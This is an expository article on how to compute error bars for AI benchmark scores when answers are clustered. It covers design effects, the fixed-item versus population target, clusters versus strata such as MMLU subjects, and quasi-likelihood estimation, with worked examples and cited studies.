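# Quasi-likelihood error bars for clustered AI benchmark scores: what means, variances and a working covariance can justify

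## What does the error bar on a benchmark score claim?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to measure what an AI system can do, and they nearly always report an average, so a language model that answers 70% of the questions correctly scores 70%. Another set of answers from the same model, or another set of similar questions, would have produced a slightly different score, so careful evaluators report a range, called an error bar, such as "70%, plus or minus 3 points". The usual formula for that range treats the answers as independent, but they are often correlated, since several questions may concern the same passage of text or an evaluator may ask the model the same question four or five times. Quasi-likelihood is a statistical method that can handle such data with assumptions about averages, spreads and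 correlations, without a complete probability model of the answers.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0%. The error bars that do appear vary in meaning. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) criticizes AI companies for commonly drawing one standard error on each side of the score. That range contains the true value about 68% of the time, but readers assume it is nearly certain to contain it.

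### The naive standard error

Any benchmark result can be written as a table with one row per item (a question or task) and one column per run (a pass over the whole benchmark). The cell for item $i$ and run $r$ holds a score $Y_{ir}$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same item can score 1 in one run and 0 in another.

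Consider an invented reading test, the passage example, with 40 passages, 5 questions about each passage and 4 runs. That makes 200 items and 800 answers, of which 70% are correct. A few of its rows might look like this:

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Item average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1, question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Passage 1, question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
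| Passage 2, question 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The mean of a random quantity is its long-run average, which for a right-or-wrong score is the probability $p$ of a correct answer. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A correct answer lies $1-p$ above the mean and occurs with probability $p$; a wrong one lies $p$ below it and occurs with probability $1-p$. So the variance is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, or 0.21 when $p = 0.70$. The covariance of two answers is the average product of their signed distances from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be right together and wrong together, and zero when they are unrelated. A correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

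For the average $\bar Y$ of $n$ answers, a general identity gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_k \operatorname{Var}(Y_k)+\sum_{k\neq l}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_k,Y_l)\Big].$$

If all the covariances are zero and every answer has the same $p$, the bracket becomes $np(1-p)$ and the variance of the average becomes $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that variance, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is the naive standard error. A standard error is the typical amount by which the average would move if somebody repeated the whole study. In the passage example, the naive standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/800}=0.0162$, or 1.6 percentage points.

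A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, because a normal distribution (the bell curve) has 95% of its mass within that distance of its centre. Here the interval is 70% plus or minus 3.2 points, or 66.8% to 73.2%. The 95% is a property of the procedure, not of this particular range. If many people repeated the study and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is called the coverage, and a nominal 95% interval with a coverage of 70% is wrong.

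### Two true values for one score

Coverage refers to repeated studies and to a true value, and both are undefined until the evaluator decides what would change between repetitions. If each repetition keeps the same 200 questions and collects new answers, the true value is the model's expected score on those questions. If each repetition also collects new passages and questions, the true value is the model's expected score over the whole population of items from which the benchmark came. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these two true values benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

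The law of total variance shows which noise belongs to which target. Write $p_i$ for the model's probability of answering item $i$ correctly. For one answer to an item picked at random,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{W}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{B}.$$

$W$ is the variance within items, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. $B$ is the variance between items, caused by differences in their difficulty. Wang (2025) calls them prediction variance and data variance in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Since $W = p-\operatorname{E}[p_i^2]$ and $B = \operatorname{E}[p_i^2]-p^2$, they sum to $p(1-p)$.

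Suppose there are $m$ items and $R$ runs, and the answers are independent given the items. If the items are fixed, the variance of the score is $W/(mR)$. $B$ drops out because the items' difficulty doesn't change when the benchmark is repeated. If the items are independent draws from a population, the variance is $B/m + W/(mR)$. More runs shrink only the second term, because repeating an item doesn't sample a new one. The naive formula gives $(B+W)/(mR)$, which is too large for fixed items. For a population it is too small when $R > 1$, because it divides $B$ by the number of answers, $mR$, instead of the number of items, $m$.

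In the passage example, differences between passages contribute 0.042 of the 0.21 variance and differences between questions within a passage contribute 0.063, so $B$ is 0.105 and $W$ is the remaining 0.105. For these 200 questions, the standard error is therefore $\sqrt{0.105/800}=0.0115$ and the right interval is plus or minus 2.2 points. The naive interval of plus or minus 3.2 points is about 40% too wide. This assumes that the model draws each answer independently, which a random seed shared by a whole run could violate. For the population target, the interval is much wider than plus or minus 3.2 points, and its width also depends on the passages because questions about one passage are not independent draws.

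With a single run and independently drawn items, the naive formula and the population formula agree. The naive formula goes wrong when an evaluator enters repeated answers as if each came from a new question, which Miller (2024) warns against in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller also calculates how much repetition helps when item difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $B$ is 1/12 and $W$ is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the variance of the population estimate by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

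Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. On average, 79.7% of the problems gave the same result all five times, so nearly all the variance lay between problems. For GPT-4.1, pooling the 495 answers gave an interval 8.6 points wide, compared with 4.1 points for the fixed problems and 18.2 for new ones. Across the 14 models with comparable settings, the pooled interval was typically about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

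To check coverage, where one has to know the true value, Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of the same size, with problem difficulties matched to those of another model, Qwen-Plus:

| Nominal 95% interval | Width (points) | Contains the expected score on these items | Contains the expected score on the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all answers independent | 8.4 | 100.0% | 66.6% |
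| Built for fixed items | 4.1 | 93.6% | 34.7% |
| Built for the population | 17.3 | 100.0% | 95.6% |

The pooled interval misses its nominal 95% coverage in both columns. The fixed-item interval covers its intended target well but the other target very badly, which matters because charts don't show which target an error bar was meant for. Even for its intended target, coverage fell to 91.3% in a simulation matched to Qwen-Turbo, whose answers hardly varied between runs.

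*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) includes a limiting case that shows the naive interval's excess width. Suppose a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Every repetition on the same problems gives exactly 50%, so the score has no sampling noise. With 200 problems and one answer each, the naive interval would still be plus or minus 6.9 points.

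### Which target should the bar describe?

Wang thinks the fixed-item interval is seldom appropriate. It suits a test whose exact questions matter, such as a driving-theory exam with a published question list, or a set of important open problems. On most benchmarks people care about the underlying ability, so the error bar has to include the noise from the choice of questions. Ye sees more uses for the fixed target, and considers it the right one for reporting performance on a published benchmark, auditing a fixed collection of items, or comparing two models on the same problems. Both make the choice depend on the claim, and they disagree mostly about which claims evaluators tend to make.

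For a single headline score, Wang seems to have the stronger argument, because hardly anybody cares about those 200 questions for their own sake. But a population interval requires somebody to define the population. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling to choose their items, and about 39% relied at least partly on readily available data. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems on the site, and they acknowledge that the population reading of their own data is an idealisation. A population interval accounts for chance in which items were drawn, but not for differences between those items and the tasks the reader has in mind.

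The choice of population can also affect an error bar far more than anything else does. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, had four language models answer a question-answering test in several languages, five times per question. For one of them, aya-expanse-8B, the score in a given language had an average standard deviation of 0.76 points across fresh answers and 1.24 points across fresh draws of test questions. The standard deviation between languages was 12.0 points. An error bar for "this model's score in a language like these" would therefore be much wider than one for "this model's score in Greek".

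Labels rarely make clear what an error bar represents. Arawjo cites one from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and objects that it doesn't specify whether the bar is a standard error or a confidence interval. (Bootstrap sampling means re-drawing from the recorded data to see how much the average moves.) If the wording is literal, re-drawing answers within problems keeps the problems fixed, so the bar describes uncertainty in the score on those particular problems and leaves out the noise from the choice of problems. This omission can matter when comparing models, because two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as noted in NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues.

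### What it means to assume only two moments

Statisticians call the mean the first moment of a distribution, and variances and covariances second moments. A complete probability model of the passage example would assign a probability to each of the $2^{800}$ possible tables of 800 right and wrong answers. The standard error of the average score depends on second moments alone, because the identity for the variance of an average contains only the variances of single answers and the covariances of pairs. If three questions about one passage failed together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest, that would be a real fact about how the model reads, but it would not change the standard error.

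For a single right-or-wrong answer, the probability $p$ of being correct determines the variance and the rest of the distribution, so no further assumption is needed. The difficulty lies entirely in how the answers depend on each other. Second-moment assumptions specify only a mean for each answer and a covariance for each pair, usually through a few shared parameters, such as a single correlation between answers about the same passage. They leave the rest of the joint distribution unspecified.

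The naive interval assumes much more. Its textbook justification is the binomial distribution, which requires all 800 answers to be mutually independent and have the same probability of being correct. Which part of that assumption fails depends on the target. If the questions are fixed, the answers may well be independent, but their probabilities differ, so the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is smaller than $p(1-p)$. If the questions are drawn from a population, each answer has the same 0.70 probability of being correct before its question is known. But two answers to the same question share its difficulty, so their covariance is $\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$, which the naive formula sets to zero.

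Means and covariances are enough to give a standard error, but using 1.96 standard errors on each side as a 95% interval also requires the average to be roughly normal. Quasi-likelihood does not remove this assumption. The central limit theorem justifies it when the average combines many independent pieces, none of them dominant. With few pieces, the approximation can fail even if every other assumption holds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated benchmarks of 100 independent questions and found that nominal 95% intervals of this type covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. In the passage example, the independent pieces for the population target are the 40 passages, not the 800 answers.

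## Which answers form a cluster, and how much do clusters widen the interval?

A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. Statisticians call a group of answers that may be correlated in this way a cluster. Clusters arise when an evaluator asks one question several times, when a test has several questions about one text, and when one question is translated into ten languages. These groupings are nested, because each answer belongs to one question and each question belongs to one passage or one original. Settings that a whole run shares, such as a random seed, apply across all passages and need separate treatment.

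### The design effect

Suppose there are $m$ questions about each passage and the model answers each question once, giving $n$ answers in all. Every answer has variance $\sigma^2$. Two answers about the same passage have correlation $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, and answers about different passages are uncorrelated. In the identity for the variance of an average, each answer then contributes its own variance, $\sigma^2$, and a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with each of the $m-1$ other answers about its passage. Adding this up over $n$ answers and dividing by $n^2$ gives

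$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The naive variance is $\sigma^2/n$, so the bracket is the true variance divided by the variance under independence. This ratio is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The interval widens by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes it about 22% wider. The design effect is 1 when $\rho$ is 0, so the naive interval is right, and it rises to $m$ when $\rho$ is 1, because all the answers on a passage then give only as much information as one answer.

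Because $m-1$ multiplies the correlation, a small correlation can widen the interval a lot when clusters are large. With $\rho=0.05$, the design effect is 1.1 for three questions per passage and about 11 for 200.

The same formula covers repeated answers to one question, with the number of answers $K$ in place of $m$. The covariance of two such answers is the between-item variance $B$, so their correlation is $\rho = B/(B+W)$. The $K$ answers are equivalent to $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which cannot exceed $1/\rho$, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out. This explains the two-thirds limit that Miller found for evenly spread difficulty, where $\rho$ is 1/3 and repeated answers to a question are equivalent to at most three independent ones.

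### Answers within questions within passages

The passage example has both kinds of cluster at once, with $K=4$ answers per question and $m=5$ questions per passage. Each answer has $K-1$ companions that answer the same question and $K(m-1)$ companions that answer other questions about the passage. Counting covariances as before, the design effect is

$$1+(K-1)\rho_{\text{question}}+K(m-1)\rho_{\text{passage}}.$$

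Differences between passages account for 0.20 of the variance of an answer, and differences between questions within a passage account for another 0.30. Answers to different questions about the same passage share only the passage, so their correlation is $\rho_{\text{passage}}=0.20$. Answers to the same question share both the passage and the question, so their correlation is $\rho_{\text{question}}=0.20+0.30=0.50$.

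An evaluator who clusters by question alone gets a design effect of $1+3\times0.50=2.5$ and an interval of plus or minus 5.0 points, up from the naive 3.2. Averaging the four answers to each question and treating the 200 averages as independent gives the same result. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a consensus across several fields for analysing data at this item level, but that isn't enough here because the 200 averages are correlated within passages. Clustering by passage gives a design effect of $1+1.5+3.2=5.7$ and an interval of plus or minus 7.6 points, so the 800 answers give about the same precision as 140 independent ones. The passage term is the largest, even though its correlation is smaller than the question term's, because each answer shares its passage with 16 answers to other questions and its question with only 3 other answers.

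Writing the variance as a sum makes it easier to see what more data would buy:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{0.042}{40}+\frac{0.063}{200}+\frac{0.105}{800}.$$

The variance between passages is divided by the number of passages, the variance between questions by the number of questions, and the variance between answers by the number of answers. Further answers to the same questions shrink only the answer term, so an unlimited number of them would still leave plus or minus 7.2 points. Unlimited questions about the same 40 passages would leave plus or minus 6.4. If the evaluator can collect only 800 answers, it is far better to spread them over 160 passages, with five questions each and one answer per question, which gives plus or minus 4.3 points. However, somebody has to find the extra passages and write their questions, while further answers to existing questions take only computing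 time.

### How large are the correlations in practice?

Early evidence comes from Miller, who computed naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP is a reading test whose questions often need counting or arithmetic, RACE-H has reading questions from high-school English exams, and MGSM has 250 school maths problems in ten languages. Miller estimated the clustered standard errors directly from the scores, without assuming a single common correlation. The last two columns below are back-calculated from the ratio of clustered to naive standard error. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, and setting that equal to $1+(m-1)\rho$, with $m$ as the average cluster size, gives $\rho$.

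| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Average size | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Design effect | Rough correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.3 |

Unequal cluster sizes distort this calculation. A passage with $n_c$ questions contributes $n_c(n_c-1)$ covariances, so a large passage's influence is more than proportional to its size, and the $m$ in the formula should be $\sum_c n_c^2/n$, which is larger than the average cluster size. If the number of questions per DROP passage had a standard deviation of half its mean, the same ratio of 3.05 would imply a correlation of 0.43 instead of 0.54. The MGSM figure is unaffected because every problem has ten versions. A single $\rho$ is also an average over passages. *Statistical Methods for Multiple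 Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that it is only an approximation when some passages have highly redundant questions and others don't.

Question generators can produce much larger clusters than passages do. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) turned 118 expert rules for maintaining industrial equipment into 5,180 multiple-choice questions of one type, about 44 per rule. Confidence intervals that treat the rule as the unit were 3.2 times as wide as intervals that treat the questions as independent. That implies a design effect of about 10 and a within-rule correlation of about 0.2.

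De Silva and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 and a design effect of 40, which would make the intervals more than six times as wide. The lower values seem right, because the accuracy of a typical model varied between rules with a standard deviation of 0.22, about what a correlation of 0.2 would produce. The 0.90 may be the reliability of a rule's average over 44 questions, which is near 0.9 when single answers correlate at about 0.2. At that lower correlation, the 5,180 questions carry about as much information as roughly 500 independent ones, compared with the 130 that De Silva and colleagues report.

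The correlation between repeated answers to one question depends heavily on the task. In the LeetCode data of Zhou and colleagues, the gap between GPT-4.1's pooled interval and its interval for new problems implies a correlation of nearly 0.9. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) collected 64 attempts per question from AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The correlation was about 0.70 on FRAMES, a test of retrieval and reasoning, and 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, whose questions require several skills at once. By the formula above, 64 attempts carry as much information as 1.4 independent answers on FRAMES and 3.2 on GAIA. Repetition therefore helps most when an agent's success on a given question is mostly luck.

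When language models act as graders, their repeated ratings of the same item can be even more strongly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* had models rate each item in the VerifyBench dataset ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. The ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

A cluster can also include answers from different models or to different versions of a question. *Who Gets Named* (2026), on whether language models name particular people in their answers, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026), on whether models simplify their answers for users who disclose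 a disability, reused each question under many user profiles and found a correlation of 0.45 for its main measure.

*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, illustrates how soon repeating tasks stops helping. With three runs per task, differences between tasks already made up 85–92% of the variance of a model's score, so even unlimited further runs would narrow the interval by only 4–8%.

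These values vary too much for an evaluator to assume a standard correlation, and the number of questions alone isn't enough to calculate the design effect. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, sensibly advises researchers to report both the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation.

### Clusters or strata?

The formulas assume the clusters are already known, but people disagree about which groups should count as clusters. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects such as history and law. A model does better in some subjects than in others, so scores within a subject resemble each other. That similarity does not by itself determine whether to treat subjects as clusters when computing the error bar.

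Economists have the same problem with people who live in the same state. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) ask why researchers cluster by state but not by gender. They conclude that the decision depends on how researchers sampled the data and, in an experiment, assigned the treatment, rather than on whether outcomes within a group are correlated.

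Their simplest example is a random sample of individuals from a whole population. The draws are independent, so the ordinary standard error is correct. If people in the same state have similar incomes, a formula that clusters by state will nevertheless give a larger standard error. This is consistent with the variance identity, because the covariances in that identity refer to repetitions of the study. If every repetition draws each person independently, the first person's income does not help predict the second's, even if the two turn out to be neighbours.

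When researchers instead draw some states first and then draw people within them, two people from the same state are in the sample partly because of a single draw. If that state had not been drawn, neither person would be in the sample. In a 2017 draft, Abadie and colleagues explained that the adjustment for clustering is needed in this case because the population contains clusters that the sample does not.

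What matters, then, is the fraction $q$ of all clusters that the sample includes. For an average over passages of equal size, a standard result on sampling from a finite population multiplies the passage term of the variance by $1-q$. With a few passages out of a vast supply, $q$ is close to 0 and the full term stays. If the sample includes every passage of interest, $q$ is 1 and the term vanishes. Survey statisticians call a group that every repetition would include a stratum. Suppose the 40 passages in the example were the 40 chapters of a manual, and the claim was only about that manual. The chapters would be strata, and the interval would shrink from 7.6 points on each side to 4.1:

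| What a repetition would draw afresh | Half-width of the 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 2.2 |
| Questions and answers, with the same 40 passages | 4.1 |
| Passages, questions and answers, with 40 passages out of 80 | 6.1 |
| Passages, questions and answers, with 40 passages out of a vast supply | 7.6 |

The correlations are the same in every row, and the naive 3.2 points is not the answer to any of them.

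Abadie and colleagues also dispute the idea that clustering standard errors is harmless when one is unsure whether to do it. They estimated the effect of attending college on earnings, using US census data on 2.6 million people. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. Their own method, which accounts for the data including every state, gave 0.0035. That result concerns a treatment effect, whose variance has extra terms, but the sampling argument applies equally to an average score.

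The rival view starts from a model of the outcomes. An analyst who treats state effects as random draws assumes that each repetition would draw new ones, and so clusters even a random sample of individuals. That is coherent if the claim is about a process that could have produced other states. For a benchmark, though, it seems better to state explicitly which passages or subjects a repetition would replace than to leave that implicit in the choice of covariance model. Analysts can't work this out from the scores either. Abadie and colleagues point out that a sample contains no information about $q$, which has to come from knowing how the data were collected.

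An experiment in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows why correlation is a poor guide to which answers form a cluster. It used differences between models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subject categories. Grouping the questions by subject gave a median correlation of 0.001, random groups gave essentially none, and grouping by difficulty gave 0.019. Sorting questions by how models scored on them can create correlated groups, but this doesn't change how the questions were selected for the test.

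### MMLU's subjects

By the sampling criterion, MMLU's subjects are strata when the score summarizes those 57 subjects, because a new edition for the same purpose would have new questions in the same subjects. The variance of the overall score is then $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_g n_g\sigma_g^2$, where subject $g$ has $n_g$ questions and variance $\sigma_g^2$ within the subject. This formula excludes differences between subjects. The naive interval includes them, so it is slightly too wide. If subjects accounted for 10% of the variance of an answer, the correct interval would be about 5% narrower. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, computed intervals for nine models as if the 14,042 questions were independent. That is a reasonable approximation for a score on these 57 subjects, as long as the questions are independent within subjects.

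*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) takes the opposite view. It reports large differences in accuracy between subjects for several open models, and treats them as a sign that the assumption of independent, homogeneous questions is misleading. The questions are not homogeneous, but differences between subjects make the naive interval too narrow only if the benchmark could have used other subjects. If the subjects are fixed, these differences are part of what the score averages over.

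*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) recalculated the variance of a composite score that includes MMLU, treating MMLU's 57 subjects as sampled clusters. MMLU's median share of the composite variance rose from 9.0% to 86.7%. If the variance from the other components stayed the same, MMLU's own variance must have grown about 66-fold, which would make its error bar roughly eight times as wide.

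Group size explains much of this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed a design with 200 MMLU questions and attributed only 7.7% of the variance of the estimated score to differences between categories, and 72.2% to differences between questions within them. But the full test averages 246 questions per subject, so even a correlation of 0.05 within subjects would give a design effect of 13. Subjects also vary in size, from 91 to 1,534 questions with a median of 173 (*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, 2026), which raises the design effect further.

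An evaluator can't assume the wide interval is correct for a claim about knowledge in general, because it treats the 57 subjects as a random draw from a list of all subjects, which they weren't. The interval is still useful as a warning that the score might have been quite different with other subjects. For the usual claim, "this model scores 70% on MMLU", treating the subjects as strata is the better choice.

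An analyst who treats subjects as strata must still choose how much weight to give each one. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compared weighting subjects by their number of questions, weighting them equally, and giving extra weight to 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The choice changed the models' scores but not their ranking. The weights also affect the error bar, because under equal weights a question in the smallest subject counts about 17 times as much as one in the largest.

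Fixed differences between groups can also distort an estimated correlation. In one comparison of prompts in different languages, *Who Gets Named* found a design effect of 3.83 calculated within each language and 5.35 with the languages pooled. Pooling counts the difference between the languages' averages as variation between prompts, even though the languages were chosen deliberately.

A stratum can also contain clusters. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) compared numerical representations of question text and found groups of similar questions within every MMLU subject it examined, with the strongest grouping in world history. If several history questions quote the same source, the evaluator should keep the subject fixed and cluster by source.

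## What is quasi-likelihood, and what does it get from means and variances alone?

The design effect of 5.7 in the passage example came from correlations of 0.20 and 0.50, but a real evaluator would not know these and would have only the table of right and wrong answers. The usual way to get an estimate and a standard error from such a table is maximum likelihood. We write the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown parameters (the likelihood), then choose the parameter values that make it largest. When answers are correlated, this requires a probability for every possible table. Wedderburn (1974), in *Quasi-likelihood functions, generalized linear models, and the Gauss-Newton method*, showed that a relation between the mean and the variance can serve many of the same purposes as a full likelihood.

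### Keeping the formula, dropping the distribution

Take the easy case first: 800 independent answers, each correct with probability $\mu$. The log of the likelihood is $\sum_i [y_i\log\mu+(1-y_i)\log(1-\mu)]$, and its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is

$$\sum_i\frac{y_i-\mu}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

Statisticians call this derivative the score function, which has nothing to do with a benchmark score. Setting it to zero gives the plain average, 0.70. The formula contains only the mean of an answer, $\mu$, and its variance, $\mu(1-\mu)$. Wedderburn kept the formula and replaced the distribution with two assumptions about each observation:

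$$\operatorname{E}(Y_i)=\mu_i(\beta),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(Y_i)=\phi V(\mu_i).$$

Here $\beta$ stands for the parameters that determine the means, such as one overall accuracy or separate accuracies for two types of question. $V$ is a known variance function, which for right-or-wrong answers is $\mu(1-\mu)$. The constant $\phi$, the dispersion parameter, allows the variance to be larger or smaller than $V$ alone implies. With these assumptions, the score function becomes the quasi-score:

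$$U(\beta)=D^{\top}V^{-1}(y-\mu)/\phi.$$

$D$ holds the derivatives of the means with respect to the parameters. For independent observations, $V$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $V(\mu_i)$. So the quasi-score divides each residual $y_i-\mu_i$ by its variance, which makes noisy observations count for less. It then multiplies each result by how strongly that observation's mean responds to $\beta$ and adds them up. The estimate is the value of $\beta$ that makes this sum zero.

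Firth (1993), in *Recent developments in quasi-likelihood methods*, recommends thinking of quasi-likelihood as an extension of least squares. The quasi-score weights the residuals themselves, which avoids a problem with the most obvious extension, choosing the $\mu$ that minimises the weighted squares, $\sum_i(y_i-\mu)^2/V(\mu)$. With 560 right answers and 240 wrong ones, that minimum is at $\mu=0.604$, almost ten points below the actual score. Moving $\mu$ towards one half increases the denominator, so the sum shrinks even though the fit gets worse.

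### Why it behaves like a real score function

Two properties of a true score function underlie the standard theory of maximum likelihood. It has mean zero at the true parameter value, and its variance equals minus its expected derivative. The quasi-score has both. For $n$ independent observations with a common mean,

$$U(\mu)=\sum_i\frac{Y_i-\mu}{\phi V(\mu)}.$$

Each residual has mean zero, so $\operatorname{E}(U)=0$. Each term has variance $\phi V/(\phi V)^2=1/(\phi V)$, so $\operatorname{Var}(U)=n/(\phi V)$. The derivative is

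$$U'(\mu)=-\frac{n}{\phi V}-\frac{V'(\mu)}{\phi V^2}\sum_i(Y_i-\mu).$$

The last sum has mean zero, so $-\operatorname{E}(U')=n/(\phi V)$, which equals the variance of $U$. This derivation uses only the mean and variance of the data. With several parameters, both sides become the matrix $D^{\top}V^{-1}D/\phi$.

The standard error follows from a straight-line approximation. Near the truth, $0=U(\hat\mu)\approx U(\mu)+(\hat\mu-\mu)U'(\mu)$, so the error $\hat\mu-\mu$ is roughly $U(\mu)$ divided by $n/(\phi V)$. Its variance is therefore

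$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)\approx\frac{\phi V(\mu)}{n}.$$

In the passage example, $\phi=1$ gives the naive variance, 0.21/800, and $\phi=5.7$ gives the variance with clustering by passage. The correlations can affect the error bar only through $\phi$.

### When is there a function to maximise?

Maximum likelihood has a curve whose peak is the estimate. Integrating the quasi-score gives a substitute, the log quasi-likelihood:

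$$Q(\mu;y)=\int_y^{\mu}\frac{y-t}{\phi V(t)}\,dt.$$

With $V(t)=t(1-t)$ and a score of 0 or 1, this is $[y\log\mu+(1-y)\log(1-\mu)]/\phi$, the ordinary log-likelihood of the answer divided by $\phi$. *Bayesian inference for generalized linear models via quasi-posteriors* (Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson, 2023) lists such closed forms. The one for this variance function allows any $y$ between 0 and 1, so it can be used for partial-credit scores, where no right-or-wrong distribution applies, and for averages. The 200 question averages in the passage example take values such as 0.25 and 0.75, and their variance is 0.131, so $\phi$ is about 0.63.

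For $Q$ to exist, the integral must be finite and the matrix of derivatives of the quasi-score must be symmetric, because the order of differentiation doesn't affect a function's second derivatives. Independent observations always satisfy the second condition, since each contributes its own integral, but correlated observations usually don't. Suppose two answers have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ that depend on those means, and a fixed correlation. Differentiating the first component of $V^{-1}(y-\mu)$ by $\mu_2$ produces a term in $(y_2-\mu_2)v_2'/v_2$, while differentiating the second by $\mu_1$ produces the same term with the subscripts exchanged. These terms generally differ, so no $Q$ has this gradient. If the variances don't depend on the means, the terms vanish and the matrix is symmetric. The symmetry condition also holds when there is only one parameter, as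 with a single benchmark average, because a one-by-one matrix is always symmetric.

Without $Q$, the analyst loses intervals and tests based on likelihood ratios. This is a fairly mild loss, because the estimate and its standard error come from $U$ and need no integral. Firth's next choice is an interval built from the quasi-score. This interval does not depend on whether the analyst works with accuracies or log odds. In the passage example, with $\phi$ known to be 5.7, it contains every $\mu$ for which $(0.70-\mu)^2\le 1.96^2\,\phi\,\mu(1-\mu)/800$. It runs from 62.0% to 77.0%, compared with 62.4% to 77.6% from adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. The difference matters more for scores near 100%, where the usual interval can include values above 100%.

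### What is optimal about it

McCullagh (1983) showed in *Quasi-Likelihood Functions* that, under second-moment assumptions alone, the estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as data accumulate, and approximately normal in large samples. Laureano (2021), in *Quasi-likelihood functions*, a slide-by-slide summary of the paper, adds that these results apply more widely than the classical theorem on least squares but are weaker because they are only approximate. The sample size that matters here is the 40 passages, not the 800 answers.

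McCullagh also proved an optimality result, and for independent units with one parameter the argument is short. Consider any estimating function (a function of data and parameters with mean zero at the truth) that is a weighted sum of residuals, $\sum_i w_i(Y_i-\mu_i)$. Write $d_i$ for the derivative of $\mu_i$ with respect to $\beta$. By the same straight-line approximation as before, setting the sum to zero gives an estimate with variance

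$$\frac{\phi\sum_i w_i^2V_i}{\big(\sum_i w_id_i\big)^2}\;\ge\;\frac{\phi}{\sum_i d_i^2/V_i}.$$

The bound is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when $w_i$ is proportional to $d_i/V_i$. Those are the weights in the quasi-score, so no other weights can do better. Kukush and Schneeweiss (2006), in *Asymptotic optimality of the quasi-score estimator*, prove the result for several parameters and a wider class of functions linear in the data. They also show that another estimator can do as well as the quasi-score estimator at every parameter value only if the two always give the same estimate. Unweighted least squares, for example, does as well only when the variance is constant.

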